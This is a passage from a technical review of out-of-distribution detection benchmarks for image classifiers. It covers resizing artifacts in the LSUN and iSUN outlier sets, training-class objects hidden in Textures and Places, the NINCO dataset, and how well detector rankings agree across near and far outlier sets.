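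Cropped LSUN is the exception among the borrowed sets because the pixel model fails on it. Most of its images are patches of nearly uniform colour and texture, which a person could easily tell from CIFAR-10 pictures. Ahmed and Courville suggest that the model fails because the patches have a similar average colour to the training images but less variation. For a single Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the log-likelihood of a value x is x²/2 lower than at the mean. This penalty averages 0.5 for values as spread out as the training data, but only 0.125 for values with the same mean and half the standard deviation. The model can therefore give a nearly uniform patch a higher likelihood than a real training image.

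A different statistic, edge strength, detects most of these patches. When Ahmed and Courville scored images with weaker edges as more anomalous, average precision on cropped LSUN rose to about 87.5%. They chose this score after inspecting the images, so the result doesn't show that one fixed statistic could work on every test set.

### How shrinking left traces in the files

Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) reported in *CSI* that the shrunken LSUN and TinyImageNet images released with ODIN contain artificial noise from faulty resizing. *Masked Contrastive Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2021) also describes visible artifacts in both sets.

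Shrinking a photograph from 256 to 32 pixels a side leaves one pixel for every block of 64. A good method blends the pixels in and around each block. Nearest-neighbour interpolation, the crudest method, keeps one pixel from each block and discards the rest. If the photograph contains black and white stripes one pixel wide, blending turns them grey, as they would look from a distance. Nearest-neighbour interpolation keeps only every eighth pixel across the stripes, so the whole striped area becomes black or white, depending on where the sampling starts. This effect, called aliasing, also turns fine detail such as leaves or brickwork into speckle and makes smooth edges jagged.

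Papers differ on which interpolation method makes the standard outlier sets look grainy. *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) attributes the grainy look to nearest-neighbour interpolation and uses bilinear interpolation to avoid it. *Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) attributes it to linear interpolation and uses the Lanczos filter instead.

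Both accounts could describe much the same problem. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (2021) shows that bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos filters all cause aliasing unless the software widens them to match how much the image shrinks. A bilinear filter of fixed width blends at most four neighbouring pixels, so at this scale it would still leave out at least 60 of the 64. Knowing which filter was used is therefore not enough to tell whether a set has the fault.

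Tack and colleagues measured the noise with a simple statistic. The total variation of an image adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(x) = Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)², over all neighbouring pairs i, j

The smoothness score is the distance between an image's total variation and the average for the training images, so a large value marks an outlier. Aliasing raises total variation because it places pixels side by side that were far apart in the original image. On the released LSUN file, the score reached an AUROC of 95.70%.

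The fault probably also helped Ahmed and Courville's pixel model, even though that model doesn't compare neighbouring pixels. Keeping single pixels preserves very bright and very dark values that blending would remove, so the faulty images may have an unusually wide range of values. This can't fully explain the model's results, because it also reached 96.84% on cropped TinyImageNet, which Liang and colleagues did not shrink.

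Larger and newer networks can also use such traces. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) studied networks that identify which web collection a photograph came from. The researchers shrank each image, enlarged it again and kept only the difference from the original. A ConvNeXt V2 network identified the source from these differences 88.46% of the time, compared with 84.21% from the ordinary images. The differences include real fine detail as well as artifacts, so the result doesn't isolate resizing faults. It does show that a network can still identify an image's source after most of the visible content is removed.

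### Scores before and after the repair

Tack and colleagues built two replacement sets, LSUN (FIX) and ImageNet (FIX), with torchvision's resizing function, which uses PIL filters that widen the more an image is shrunk. LSUN (FIX) contains 1,000 random images from each of LSUN's ten scene categories. ImageNet (FIX) contains 10,000 images from a 30-class subset of ImageNet, excluding four classes that overlap with CIFAR-10.

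They then compared several detectors for CIFAR-10 on the old and new sets. Rotation prediction trains a network to recognise how far an image has been rotated, and treats an image as an outlier if the network does badly on it. A variant also uses shifted images. CSI, their own method, trains a network to match altered copies of the same image while separating them from rotated copies and from other images. These methods need no class labels, unlike the standard classifier, whose detector is MSP. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

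| Detector | LSUN, released | LSUN (FIX) | TinyImageNet, released | ImageNet (FIX) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness score | 95.7 | 44.1 | 90.5 | 52.8 |
| Rotation prediction | 89.2 | 77.7 | 90.5 | 83.2 |
| Rotation and shift prediction | 92.8 | 81.6 | 94.2 | 86.7 |
| CSI | 97.5 | 90.3 | 97.6 | 93.3 |
| Standard classifier | 90.7 | 87.5 | 88.3 | 87.4 |

The smoothness score drops to about chance on both replacements, so roughness no longer distinguishes them from in-distribution images. The trained detectors also get worse, by varying amounts. For CSI on LSUN, the share of pairs ranked incorrectly rises from 2.5% to 9.7%.

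The replacement can also change which detector scores higher. Rotation prediction beats the standard classifier by 2.2 percentage points on the released TinyImageNet file but trails it by 4.2 on ImageNet (FIX). The variant with shifts also goes from ahead to behind on both pairs of sets. A researcher using the released files could therefore have concluded that a network trained without labels was the better detector.

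The image sets in each comparison differ in more than how they were resized. The released LSUN file comes from LSUN's test images and the replacement comes from its training images. The two ImageNet sets cover different classes. The LSUN pair is the closer match because both sets contain the same ten kinds of scene.

*Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (Anirudh and Thiagarajan, 2022) removed this uncertainty by shrinking the same 10,000 LSUN test images in several ways. It used a ResNet-34 and the resizing filters in Pillow, the current version of PIL. The table shows FPR95 in per cent, with the results for the bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos filters given as a range.

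| Score | CIFAR-10, nearest-neighbour | CIFAR-10, other filters | CIFAR-100, nearest-neighbour | CIFAR-100, other filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 41.5 | 45.3–47.8 | 69.0 | 80.0–84.0 |
| Energy | 28.6 | 32.0–34.5 | 52.4 | 81.4–84.9 |
| Gram | 1.8 | 46.2–49.0 | 38.7 | 76.0–78.1 |

With CIFAR-10 as the training set, the Gram score detects the aliased images almost perfectly but is about as weak as MSP on images resized with other filters. The photographs are the same, so the resizing must cause the difference. Gram matrices capture texture, which may make the score unusually sensitive to speckle. MSP changes much less, by four to six points. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, energy beats MSP by 17 points on the aliased images, but this advantage mostly disappears with the other filters, and energy is slightly worse than MSP with bilinear resizing. Anirudh and Thiagarajan found that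 their detector also did worse without aliasing, though its error on CIFAR-10 rose only from 7.1% to between 13.0% and 14.3%.

In Ming and colleagues' Waterbirds experiment, Gram accepted an average of only 0.65% of the non-spurious outliers across three sets. Two of the sets were LSUN and iSUN, so aliasing could have helped. But the third was SVHN, whose images of house numbers need no shrinking, and the low average means that Gram accepted less than 2% of them. Gram therefore does not need aliasing to do well on a non-spurious set.

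### iSUN and the files in current use

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether iSUN has the same fault. Sastry and Oore describe the shrunken iSUN images as part of the same release as the faulty sets, so Liang and colleagues probably used the same code for all three. The pixel model's 99.21% on iSUN is also very close to its results on the shrunken LSUN and TinyImageNet files, but this is weak evidence because the model also succeeds on cropped images. Comparing the smoothness score of the iSUN file with that of the original photographs after careful resizing would settle the question.

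If iSUN does share the fault, a detector could pass both tests because of the same speckle, which makes agreement between iSUN and LSUN even weaker as independent confirmation. Tack and colleagues provided no repaired version of iSUN, so a researcher who replaces LSUN with LSUN (FIX) may still have the problem in iSUN.

Researchers kept using the released files after the fault became known. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021), a comparison of detectors across datasets, used Liang and colleagues' shrunken LSUN and TinyImageNet sets. In 2026, Lee, Yang and colleagues still tested on shrunken LSUN and iSUN. They mention no repair to either set, which suggests they used the original files. If a paper reports "LSUN (resize)" without naming the file or the resizing method, readers can't tell how much the artifacts contributed to the result.

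### Failures that unrelated images revealed

An easy test can still be worth running, because some detectors fail it. The best-known examples are likelihood models, which learn to assign a probability density to every possible image. A detector can use this density as its score, on the reasoning that unfamiliar images should be improbable. With this score, PixelCNN++ and Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 each have an AUROC of 8.3% on SVHN, according to figures that Tack and colleagues collected from earlier papers.

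The model gave the house number a higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 image in about 92% of pairs. Ahmed and Courville's explanation for the cropped LSUN patches may apply here too, because close-ups of digits tend to have less variation than photographs of animals and vehicles. Reversing the score would improve the SVHN result but worsen others. On the shrunken ImageNet images, for example, PixelCNN++'s AUROC would fall from 64.2% to 35.8%.

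A near-OOD test would not have revealed this problem. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC of PixelCNN++ is 52.6%, which suggests that its likelihood is a poor indicator of whether an image is an outlier. The SVHN result is more specific and more worrying, since the model systematically assigns higher likelihood to a kind of image it never saw in training. Ahmed and Courville, who otherwise criticize unrelated outlier sets, accept that these sets can help diagnose such problems.

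Later corrections show that the SVHN test is useful but limited. Adjusting the likelihood for the complexity of each image raises the AUROC of PixelCNN++ on SVHN from 8.3% to 92.9%. But the AUROC rises only from 52.6% to 53.5% on CIFAR-100, and falls from 64.2% to 58.9% on the shrunken ImageNet images. The correction fixes the model's high likelihoods for house numbers without making it a good detector in general. It helps Glow more widely, raising the AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 58.2% to 73.6%.

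Unrelated images were enough to expose MSP as a poor detector on UrbanCars, and scene photographs did the same for rotation prediction. Tack and colleagues trained a rotation-prediction detector on their 30-class subset of ImageNet and used Places365 as the outliers. Its AUROC was 52.6%, close to guessing, although it reached 89.9% on Textures. CSI reached 78.3% on Places365.

### What a trivial baseline proves

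The smoothness score gets an AUROC of 95.7% on the released LSUN file without recognising any objects, so a similar result from a neural network is not evidence that the network recognises objects. Such a result also doesn't show that the network relied on roughness, because the LSUN photographs differ from CIFAR-10 in their subjects and layout too.

The standard classifier's MSP score had an AUROC of 90.7% on the released LSUN file, five points below the smoothness score, so it evidently didn't make full use of the roughness. In Anirudh and Thiagarajan's experiment, MSP also depended only slightly on the resizing method when the training set was CIFAR-10, while Gram depended on it very strongly. A simple baseline's success on the test therefore doesn't show how much a detector relies on the suspected cue. That can be tested by changing only the cue and keeping the photographs the same.

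Repairing the files removes one shortcut but may leave others. The smoothness score has an AUROC of 44.1% on LSUN (FIX), but this rules out only differences in overall roughness, and a detector could still use colour or the layout of a room. A simple statistic can also succeed without a processing fault. Tack and colleagues used SVHN images at their original size, and the smoothness score still reached 85.88%, only slightly below the standard classifier's 88.6%.

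There is less evidence on Textures, because neither Ahmed and Courville nor Tack and colleagues ran their simple baselines on it. *Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* reports that sets of simpler images, including Textures and SVHN, are easier to detect than LSUN or TinyImageNet, and suggests that statistics such as entropy can measure this simplicity. A low-level shortcut is therefore plausible for Textures, but only running a simple baseline on those images would show how well it works.

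## What the test images contain

Textures, LSUN and iSUN are non-spurious only if their images contain no objects from the training classes and don't show the training surroundings. A photo of a zebra against a plain wall fails the first condition for an ImageNet classifier, because zebra is an ImageNet class. A photo of an empty lake contains no bird, but it fails the second condition for the bird classifier because it shows one of the training environments. Both kinds of image tend to raise a detector's measured error, but only accepting the lake is a mistake.

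### Known objects in the ImageNet outlier sets

For *In or Out?* (2023), Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein drew 400 random images from each of the common outlier sets for ImageNet-1k classifiers and checked them for objects from the 1,000 training classes. They counted an image as contaminated if it showed such an object, even in the background. They ignored images they couldn't judge, which made up at most 6.7% of any sample.

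Objects from a training class appeared in 25.6% of the Textures images that could be judged and 20.2% of those from ImageNet-O. Given the sample sizes, both figures have a margin of error of about four percentage points.

The Textures labels are usually right. A picture of a zebra belongs in the "striped" category, but zebra is also an ImageNet class. The 25.6% therefore applies only to ImageNet classifiers. CIFAR-10 has no class for zebras or spider webs, so the share for a CIFAR-10 classifier is probably much lower, though the audit did not measure it.

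Some of the contamination is obvious from the labels. Four of the 47 texture categories nearly match the names of ImageNet classes: bubbly (bubble), honeycombed (honeycomb), cobwebbed (spider web) and spiralled (spiral). The version of Textures used to test the ViM score leaves out these four, but Bitterwolf and colleagues still found known objects in 20.0% of it. The four categories make up 8.5% of Textures, so even if every image in them is contaminated, they account for only a third of the 25.6% of images that are contaminated overall. The rest contain objects that comparing labels would miss.

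ImageNet-O contains 2,000 images from ImageNet-21k, a larger collection that includes ImageNet-1k. Its makers excluded the 1,000 training classes by name, but some of the remaining categories overlap with them, as pickle does with cucumber. To make the set difficult, they kept images that a ResNet-50 confidently labelled as one of 200 ImageNet classes. This may also have favoured images that show known objects, since those are likely to get confident labels.

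The highest figure, 59.5%, is for Huang and Li's Places images, even though the categories were hand-picked. Hayfields contain hay and cornfields contain corn, both of which are ImageNet classes. ImageNet also has classes for seashores and lakeshores, which cover many pictures of oceans and lagoons. Only 2.5% of the suite's iNaturalist plant images were contaminated. Comparing labels evidently works much better for photographs of a single plant species than for scenes.

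### When accepting an outlier is correct

Test images that contain objects from in-distribution (ID) classes can penalise the better classifier. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared a vision transformer (ViT) with a weaker ResNet-50, using maximum softmax probability (MSP) as the score. For both networks, the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images was an MSP of 38%. One test image shows a pole beside an otherwise empty desert road. The ViT recognises the pole, which is an ImageNet class, and accepts the image. The ResNet-50 recognises nothing with enough confidence to accept it. The usual scoring counts the ViT's acceptance as an error and the ResNet-50's rejection as correct.

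A second photograph shows a flying fox, a large bat that is not an ImageNet class, with oranges in the background. The ViT labels the image "orange" with high confidence. The ResNet-50 labels it "squirrel monkey", but its confidence is so low that it rejects the image, which again counts as a success.

The second example is open to dispute. Someone who sorts photographs by their main subject would say the ViT should have rejected the flying fox. Bitterwolf and colleagues define an outlier as an image with no training-class object anywhere in it, and they say current evaluations assume this definition. If only the main subject counted, the contamination figures would be lower but not zero, since a zebra or a honeycomb is often the main subject.

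Simple arithmetic shows how much contamination can distort a score. Let c be the share of contaminated images, a the share of those images that the detector accepts, and f its error rate on the genuine outliers. Then

measured FPR95 = c × a + (1 − c) × f

A detector that makes no real errors has f = 0. If it accepts test images with known objects as often as ordinary ID images, then a = 0.95, and its measured FPR95 on Textures is 0.256 × 0.95, or about 24%. Its AUROC is similarly limited to 1 − c/2, because an ordinary ID image scores higher than a test image with a known object only half the time. The table applies both formulas to the shares that Bitterwolf and colleagues measured.

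| Outlier set | Images with a known object | FPR95 of an ideal detector | AUROC of an ideal detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 57% | 70% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 24% | 87% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 19% | 90% |
| Textures without the four categories | 20.0% | 19% | 90% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5% | 98% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 2% | 99% |

A detector can beat these figures only by rejecting known objects. Suppose detector A accepts 95% of the images with known objects and 10% of the genuine outliers, while detector B accepts 50% and 20%. B is worse on both kinds of image, but its measured FPR95 on Textures would be better, at 27.7% compared with 31.8% for A.

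Contamination also makes detectors look more alike. If two detectors accept the same share of known objects, the measured gap between their error rates is (1 − c) times the real gap. In Huang and Li's experiments on Textures, FPR95 was 82.73% for MSP and 52.23% for the Mahalanobis score. If both accepted 95% of the known objects, their error rates on genuine outliers were about 78.5% and 37.5%, a gap of 41 points rather than the published 30.5.

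Bitterwolf and colleagues observed this effect when they removed the contaminated images from their samples. In Species, a collection of wildlife photographs, 57.0% of the images contained known objects, many of them mushrooms. Removing these images lowered a ViT's FPR95 by 25.6 percentage points with MSP and by 33.2 with the Mahalanobis score. On Places, the reductions were 19.6 and 26.3 points. For one strong detector, more than 85% of the apparent errors on Species were images with known objects, so its error rate on the remaining images was at most about 35% of the measured rate.

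Contamination also makes outlier sets harder to compare. With the Swin-B network, the best variant of Hassan and colleagues' method had an FPR95 of 16.01% on iNaturalist and 66.20% on Places. If they used Huang and Li's images and the detector accepted 95% of the known objects, its error on genuine outliers was about 14% on iNaturalist and 24% on Places. If it accepted only 80%, the figures would be about 14% and 46%. Much of the apparent difficulty of Places could therefore come from contamination, but the published score doesn't show how much.

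### How NINCO was built

Bitterwolf and colleagues created a replacement called NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), which has 5,879 images in 64 classes. They took 35 of the classes from Species. The others include foods, household objects and a few scenes, such as forest paths.

They first checked whether each candidate class could fall under any ImageNet class, using biological taxonomy, Wikipedia and the definitions in WordNet, the lexical database that supplies ImageNet's classes. They ruled out a candidate if it matched even one keyword of a training class. ImageNet's orangutan class, for example, lists the word "orangutan" and the scientific name of the Bornean species. A Sumatran orangutan can't serve as an outlier because it matches the first keyword, despite being a different species. A northern elephant seal qualifies as an outlier because it lacks the external ears of a sea lion.

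They then inspected every image themselves instead of hiring crowd workers. To help them remember the 1,000 training classes, they displayed a ViT's five most likely classes beside each image. They removed images in which a training-class object was even partly visible, doubtful cases, and images that didn't show the intended object, such as photographs of animal tracks. They argue that people have to do this work, because software that could reliably filter difficult images would already be a solution to the problem being tested.

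The ViT's suggestions may have drawn attention during the inspection to objects that a ViT recognises. Bitterwolf and colleagues looked for varied and difficult classes, so the average error on NINCO does not estimate the error on outliers in general.

NINCO also addresses only the problem of test images that contain training-class objects, so it can still include spurious outliers. One of its classes is the Galápagos fur seal, which networks often confuse with ImageNet's sea lion. If both animals tend to appear on rocky shores, a fur seal photograph can pass the inspectors' rules and still have the same kind of background as the sea lion training images.

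Bitterwolf and colleagues also sampled images from eleven of the older sets, removed the contaminated ones, and released the remaining 2,715 for researchers who want to keep using those sets. Comparing a detector's scores on the full and cleaned versions shows how much the contamination affects them.

### Whether the scenes share the training surroundings

The ImageNet audit recorded objects rather than surroundings, and it did not cover LSUN or iSUN. Ming and colleagues treat both as non-spurious for Waterbirds, citing common practice. Comparing their scene types with those in Waterbirds gives a rough idea of how well that label fits.

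The water backgrounds in Waterbirds are oceans and lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests. Seven of LSUN's ten scene types are mostly indoors: bedrooms, kitchens, living rooms, dining rooms, restaurants, classrooms and conference rooms. These photographs should rarely show a lake or a forest, except through a window. The other three are bridges, which often cross water, and towers and church exteriors, which often have trees nearby. If the test images are spread evenly over the ten types, up to 30% of them could show something like a training background.

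iSUN is a greater risk. SUN, the source of its photographs, includes natural scenes such as forests. An iSUN image could therefore show a training environment as its whole subject, much like the empty scenes in the spurious test set. The number of such images depends on which photographs Xu, Ehinger and colleagues selected.

Ming and colleagues describe scene photographs as more similar to the training images than pictures of numbers are. They use this to explain why, at r = 0.7, the energy score's FPR95 is 43.22% on iSUN but 25.53% on SVHN. They mean similar in subject matter, which is compatible with calling iSUN non-spurious. But the error would also rise if some iSUN photographs contained water or woodland.

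We can estimate what share of the photographs would have to show the same surroundings as the training images to explain the whole difference. Suppose those photographs produced the same error as the spurious outliers, 74.22%, and the rest produced the same error as house numbers. Then about 36% of the images in each of iSUN and LSUN would have to be spurious outliers. For LSUN, this is more than the share of outdoor scenes.

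The photographs are the same at every correlation, so the required share should be the same too, but for iSUN it is about 10% at r = 0.5 and 44% at r = 0.9. These estimates are very rough because the error rates vary so much between training runs, but they suggest that shared surroundings are at most part of the explanation. A more direct test would be to mark the LSUN and iSUN photographs that contain open water or woodland, and compare the detector's error on them with its error on the rest.

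The other two tasks raise similar doubts. For the hair-colour classifier, Ming and colleagues describe the non-spurious images as free of human faces. Some photographs of classrooms and restaurants probably do contain faces, though much smaller ones than in a CelebA portrait. In ColorMNIST, the environment is the background colour, so a plain pink surface contains a training environment as fully as the background of a digit does. Cimpoi and colleagues did not exclude red, purple, green or pink surfaces when they collected Textures.

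Some ImageNet classes are surroundings rather than objects. A picture of an empty lakeshore, for example, is in-distribution for an ImageNet classifier because "lakeshore" is a training class. Anyone building a spurious test set for ImageNet would have to avoid surroundings that are also classes.

### Known classes in the data used to fit the detector

A test can also go wrong when the images are correctly labelled but the detector has already learned from the supposedly unknown class. The preprint *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, July 2026) describes a case from a benchmark of document images. Memos served as the unknown class, although the network had trained on memos and the data used to fit the detector still included them.

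The detector's AUROC was 32.6%, well below chance, because it ranked memos as more typical than held-out documents from the known classes. When Balachandran deleted the memos and retrained the network, AUROC rose to 91.1%. The AUROC of the ordinary Mahalanobis score rose from 55.5% to 93.7%.

This kind of leak is an easy mistake when a researcher builds a difficult near-OOD test by declaring one of a dataset's own classes unknown. Balachandran proposes a check that needs no retraining. It flags a test if both of these conditions hold:

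- A linear classifier that has access to the labels separates the outliers from the ID data with an AUROC of at least 95%.
- Neither the Mahalanobis score nor nearest-neighbour distance reaches an AUROC of 65%.

The reasoning is that a network learns to separate its training classes, so a classifier with labels can easily pick out a leaked class, while a detector fitted on that class still gives it high scores. In trials with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the check flagged 18 of 20 tests with a deliberate leak and one of 32 without. It flagged none of the 20 clean tests that used the same network and outlier class as the leaked tests and differed only in leaving that class out of the fitting data.

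Balachandran then ran the check on 24 standard pairs of training and outlier datasets. The networks were a ResNet-50 and a ViT, each trained once on CIFAR-10 and once on CIFAR-100. The check flagged none of the 18 far-OOD pairs, which included Textures and SVHN but not LSUN or iSUN. It flagged one of the six near-OOD pairs, a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the outliers. The fitting data contained no CIFAR-10 images, so this was a false alarm, which happened because that network has trouble telling the two datasets apart.

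The result for Textures is expected, because nobody would normally include Textures images when fitting a CIFAR detector. Using an unrelated dataset is still an advantage, because a researcher who splits a single dataset can avoid the leak only by removing the unknown classes before training and retraining the network for each new split.

The check needs more testing. All 52 trials used the same four networks, so they are not independent. Balachandran also chose the thresholds after seeing the memo leak. That leak appeared clearly in the features of the detector under study, which measure how the network responds to small internal changes, but the check flagged it in only two of five runs when it used the network's ordinary features, which Balachandran recommends.

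A test set can also pass the check and still contain known objects. STL-10, one of the outlier sets, shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10, but the check flagged neither CIFAR-10 network on it. The better of the two distance scores reached an AUROC of 80.3% with the ResNet-50 and 76.7% with the ViT. If STL-10's classes are equally common, a detector that scored the shared classes like ordinary ID images could not exceed 55%. Both detectors must therefore have given low scores to many pictures of known animals and vehicles, probably because they came from a different source.

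## Whether results carry over to other benchmarks

Textures, LSUN and iSUN would be more useful if results on them predicted results on harder outliers. They would still help a researcher choose a detector if error rates were higher on the harder sets, as long as the detectors ranked in the same order. The order often changes on spurious outliers, as the Waterbirds and CelebA experiments showed. Near-OOD sets allow a broader comparison because researchers have run dozens of detectors on them.

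### Near and far sets in OpenOOD v1.5

*OpenOOD v1.5* implements 40 detection methods and tests them on common sets of outliers:

| Training data | Near-OOD sets | Far-OOD sets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-1k, or 200 of its classes | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

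SSB-hard contains 49,000 images from 980 categories of ImageNet-21K. For the CIFAR classifiers, test sets are grouped by content, with objects in the near sets and digits, textures or scenes in the far sets. ImageNet has 1,000 varied training classes, which makes it hard to say what is close in meaning, so its test sets are grouped by measured difficulty instead. Detectors therefore score lower on the ImageNet near sets partly because those sets were classed as near for being difficult, but this grouping does not determine how the detectors rank against each other.

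The suite leaves out the shrunken LSUN images because of their resizing artifacts, and it doesn't include iSUN. Its results therefore apply directly to Textures, but only indirectly to the shrunken LSUN images and iSUN.

With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1k, MSP has an average AUROC of 85.2% on the far sets and 76.0% on the near sets. ASH, a 2023 method that removes most of the activations in a late layer before scoring, reaches 95.7% and 78.2%, a gain of more than ten percentage points on the far sets but only about two on the near sets. *OpenOOD v1.5* suggests that this difference may be partly because researchers have mostly designed and evaluated methods on far sets.

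Far sets are sometimes harder than near sets. For CIFAR-100, nine of the 19 scores compared below have a higher AUROC on the near sets. MSP, for example, reaches 80.3% on the near sets and 77.8% on the far ones.

### How well the rankings agree

*OpenOOD v1.5* describes near-OOD AUROC as roughly proportional to far-OOD AUROC, so that a gain on one is likely to bring a gain on the other. The published tables allow a closer check with Spearman's rank correlation:

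ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of detectors and d is the difference between a detector's two ranks. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

The table applies this to the 19 scores that work on an ordinary trained classifier and have results for all four training sets. The last column leaves out the four scores with the lowest near-OOD AUROC on each training set.

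| Training data | ρ between near and far, all 19 scores | ρ without the four weakest |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| ImageNet-1k | 0.42 | −0.17 |

On CIFAR-10, the ranking of scores on the far sets predicts their ranking on the near sets well. On the other three training sets, most of the agreement comes from a few scores that do badly everywhere. The far sets can identify those scores, but they help little in choosing the best of the remaining 15 for near outliers. With 15 scores, a correlation must be above about 0.5 in magnitude to be clearly different from zero, so the −0.17 is not evidence that the order reverses.

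The ImageNet results also differ between individual test sets. The table gives AUROC in per cent for six of the scores. The NINCO figures are calculated from the published near-OOD averages and the SSB-hard results.

| Score | Textures | iNaturalist | SSB-hard | NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViM | 98.0 | 89.6 | 65.5 | 78.6 |
| KNN | 97.1 | 86.4 | 62.6 | 79.6 |
| ASH | 96.9 | 97.1 | 72.9 | 83.5 |
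| Mahalanobis | 89.8 | 63.7 | 48.5 | 62.4 |
| Energy | 88.7 | 90.6 | 72.1 | 79.7 |
| MSP | 82.4 | 88.4 | 72.1 | 80.0 |

ViM ranks first of the 19 methods on Textures but 14th on SSB-hard, while MSP ranks 17th on Textures and fifth on SSB-hard. A developer who replaced MSP with ViM because of the Textures results would gain 15.5 points on that benchmark but lose about 6.5 on SSB-hard and 1.3 on NINCO. The Mahalanobis score beats MSP by seven points on Textures but is slightly worse than guessing on SSB-hard.

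Textures is the least informative of the three far sets. Its ranking has a correlation of only 0.13 with the rankings on each of the two near sets, SSB-hard and NINCO. The correlations are 0.67 and 0.43 for iNaturalist, and 0.62 and 0.65 for OpenImage-O. The rankings on the two near sets have a correlation of 0.79 with each other. The top 12 scores on SSB-hard are within two points of one another, so their exact order means little, but ViM, KNN and Mahalanobis fall by much more than that.

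These ImageNet figures come from a single ResNet-50, and which score works best also depends on the network. *OpenOOD v1.5* found that the relative Mahalanobis score, which corrects the Mahalanobis distance for how unusual an image is overall, works much better with transformers than with ResNets. In 2021, *No True State-of-the-Art?* tested MSP, ODIN and Mahalanobis on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN and concluded that detection methods are inconsistent across datasets.

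### A test set from ImageNet's own mistakes

Near and far out-of-distribution sets usually come from a different source than the training images, which can help a detector reject them. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, avoided this by looking for outliers inside ImageNet's validation set. An earlier project had relabelled all 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without a class. Two annotators examined each of these using reverse image search, a language model's description and examples of similar classes, and a third helped settle disagreements. They confirmed 655 images as outliers from 522 classes, found a training class in 962 and left 980 undecided.

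The table shows results for EVA02-L, a large vision transformer. For each set it gives the lowest FPR95 among 21 detectors. Mahalanobis++ is the Mahalanobis score computed on features scaled to length one.

| Outlier set | Images | Lowest FPR95 | Best detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 10,000 | 1.2% | ViM |
| OpenImage-O | 17,632 | 5.8% | Mahalanobis++ |
| Older sets, cleaned | 2,715 | 12.2% | Mahalanobis++ |
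| NINCO | 5,879 | 16.9% | Mahalanobis++ |
| ImageNet-OOD | 31,802 | 18.8% | NECO |
| Textures | 5,640 | 21.2% | Mahalanobis++ |
| SSB-hard | 49,000 | 33.1% | ViM |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 655 | 65.0% | Mahalanobis++ |

Even these figures are optimistic, because a developer has to choose a detector before seeing the outliers. The new set has 655 images, which gives a standard error of only about 1.9 points, too little to explain the set's difficulty.

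The way the images were selected explains some of it. People checked ImageNet's labels when it was built, so the remaining outliers are images that people mistook for a training class. More than half show a close relative of the labelled class, such as a black-footed cat labelled as a lynx. The 65.0% therefore doesn't estimate the error on ordinary outliers. The training images may also contain similar mistakes. If they include black-footed cats labelled as lynxes, a detector that accepts another one is following its training data. Rozumnyi and colleagues did not test this.

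The error is 48 points higher than on NINCO, but the difference could come from the common source, the more confusing objects, or both.

Rankings of networks carry over to other benchmarks better than rankings of detection scores. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight networks, using the best detector for each network on each set. The networks' ranking by FPR95 on Textures has a correlation of 0.98 with their ranking on NINCO and 0.76 with their ranking on Fi-ImageNet-1k. Without ResNet-50, which is last on all three, the correlations are still 0.96 and 0.64. Textures may therefore be more useful for choosing a network than for choosing a score, though eight networks are a small sample. The plant images are too easy to be useful for choosing a network, because seven of the eight have error rates between 0.8% and 1.7%.

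### Known objects affect strong networks more

The effect of contamination in Textures appears to differ between the two benchmarks. With a ResNet-50, *OpenOOD v1.5* found almost no difference between the full set and the images that Bitterwolf and colleagues had verified as outliers. MSP's AUROC was 82.4% on the full set and 82.8% on the verified images. With EVA02-L, Rozumnyi and colleagues found that the same kind of cleaning lowered the best FPR95 from 21.2% to 9.7%.

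The stronger network probably recognises more of the known objects, as in Bitterwolf and colleagues' desert-road example. If about a quarter of the Textures images contain a known object, the EVA02-L figures imply that the detector accepted roughly half of that quarter.

*OpenOOD v1.5* uses the version of Textures in which about 20% of the images contain known objects. With the ResNet-50, ViM evidently gave most of these images low scores. Even if it separated all the genuine outliers perfectly, its overall AUROC of 98.0% would require an AUROC of about 90% on the images with known objects. ViM therefore ranks first on Textures partly because it scores pictures of training classes below ordinary ID images.

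### Outliers that the network saw in pretraining

A network may have seen images similar to the test outliers before training on the ID classes, which could inflate its detection scores. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) raise this concern in *ICONIC-444* about ImageNet-OOD, whose images come from ImageNet-21K, because many modern networks train on ImageNet-21K before ImageNet-1k. The same concern applies to SSB-hard, whose images also come from ImageNet-21K. EVA02-L is one of the networks that learned from ImageNet-21K labels.

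Rozumnyi and colleagues compared seven pairs of networks, each with one network pretrained on ImageNet-21K and one without that pretraining. Pretraining lowered the best FPR95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k in every pair, by 4.7 points on average. This could come from better features in general or from familiarity with the particular outlier classes. Retraining the networks without those classes would separate the two explanations.

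A developer who deploys the same pretrained network still benefits from the exposure when the outliers are of a kind included in pretraining. The score is misleading only as an estimate of how well the detector handles kinds of object that were absent from pretraining. Textures isn't part of ImageNet-21K, but its pictures came from Google and Flickr, so a large web collection used for pretraining could include them too.

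### Why the order changes for zero-shot detectors

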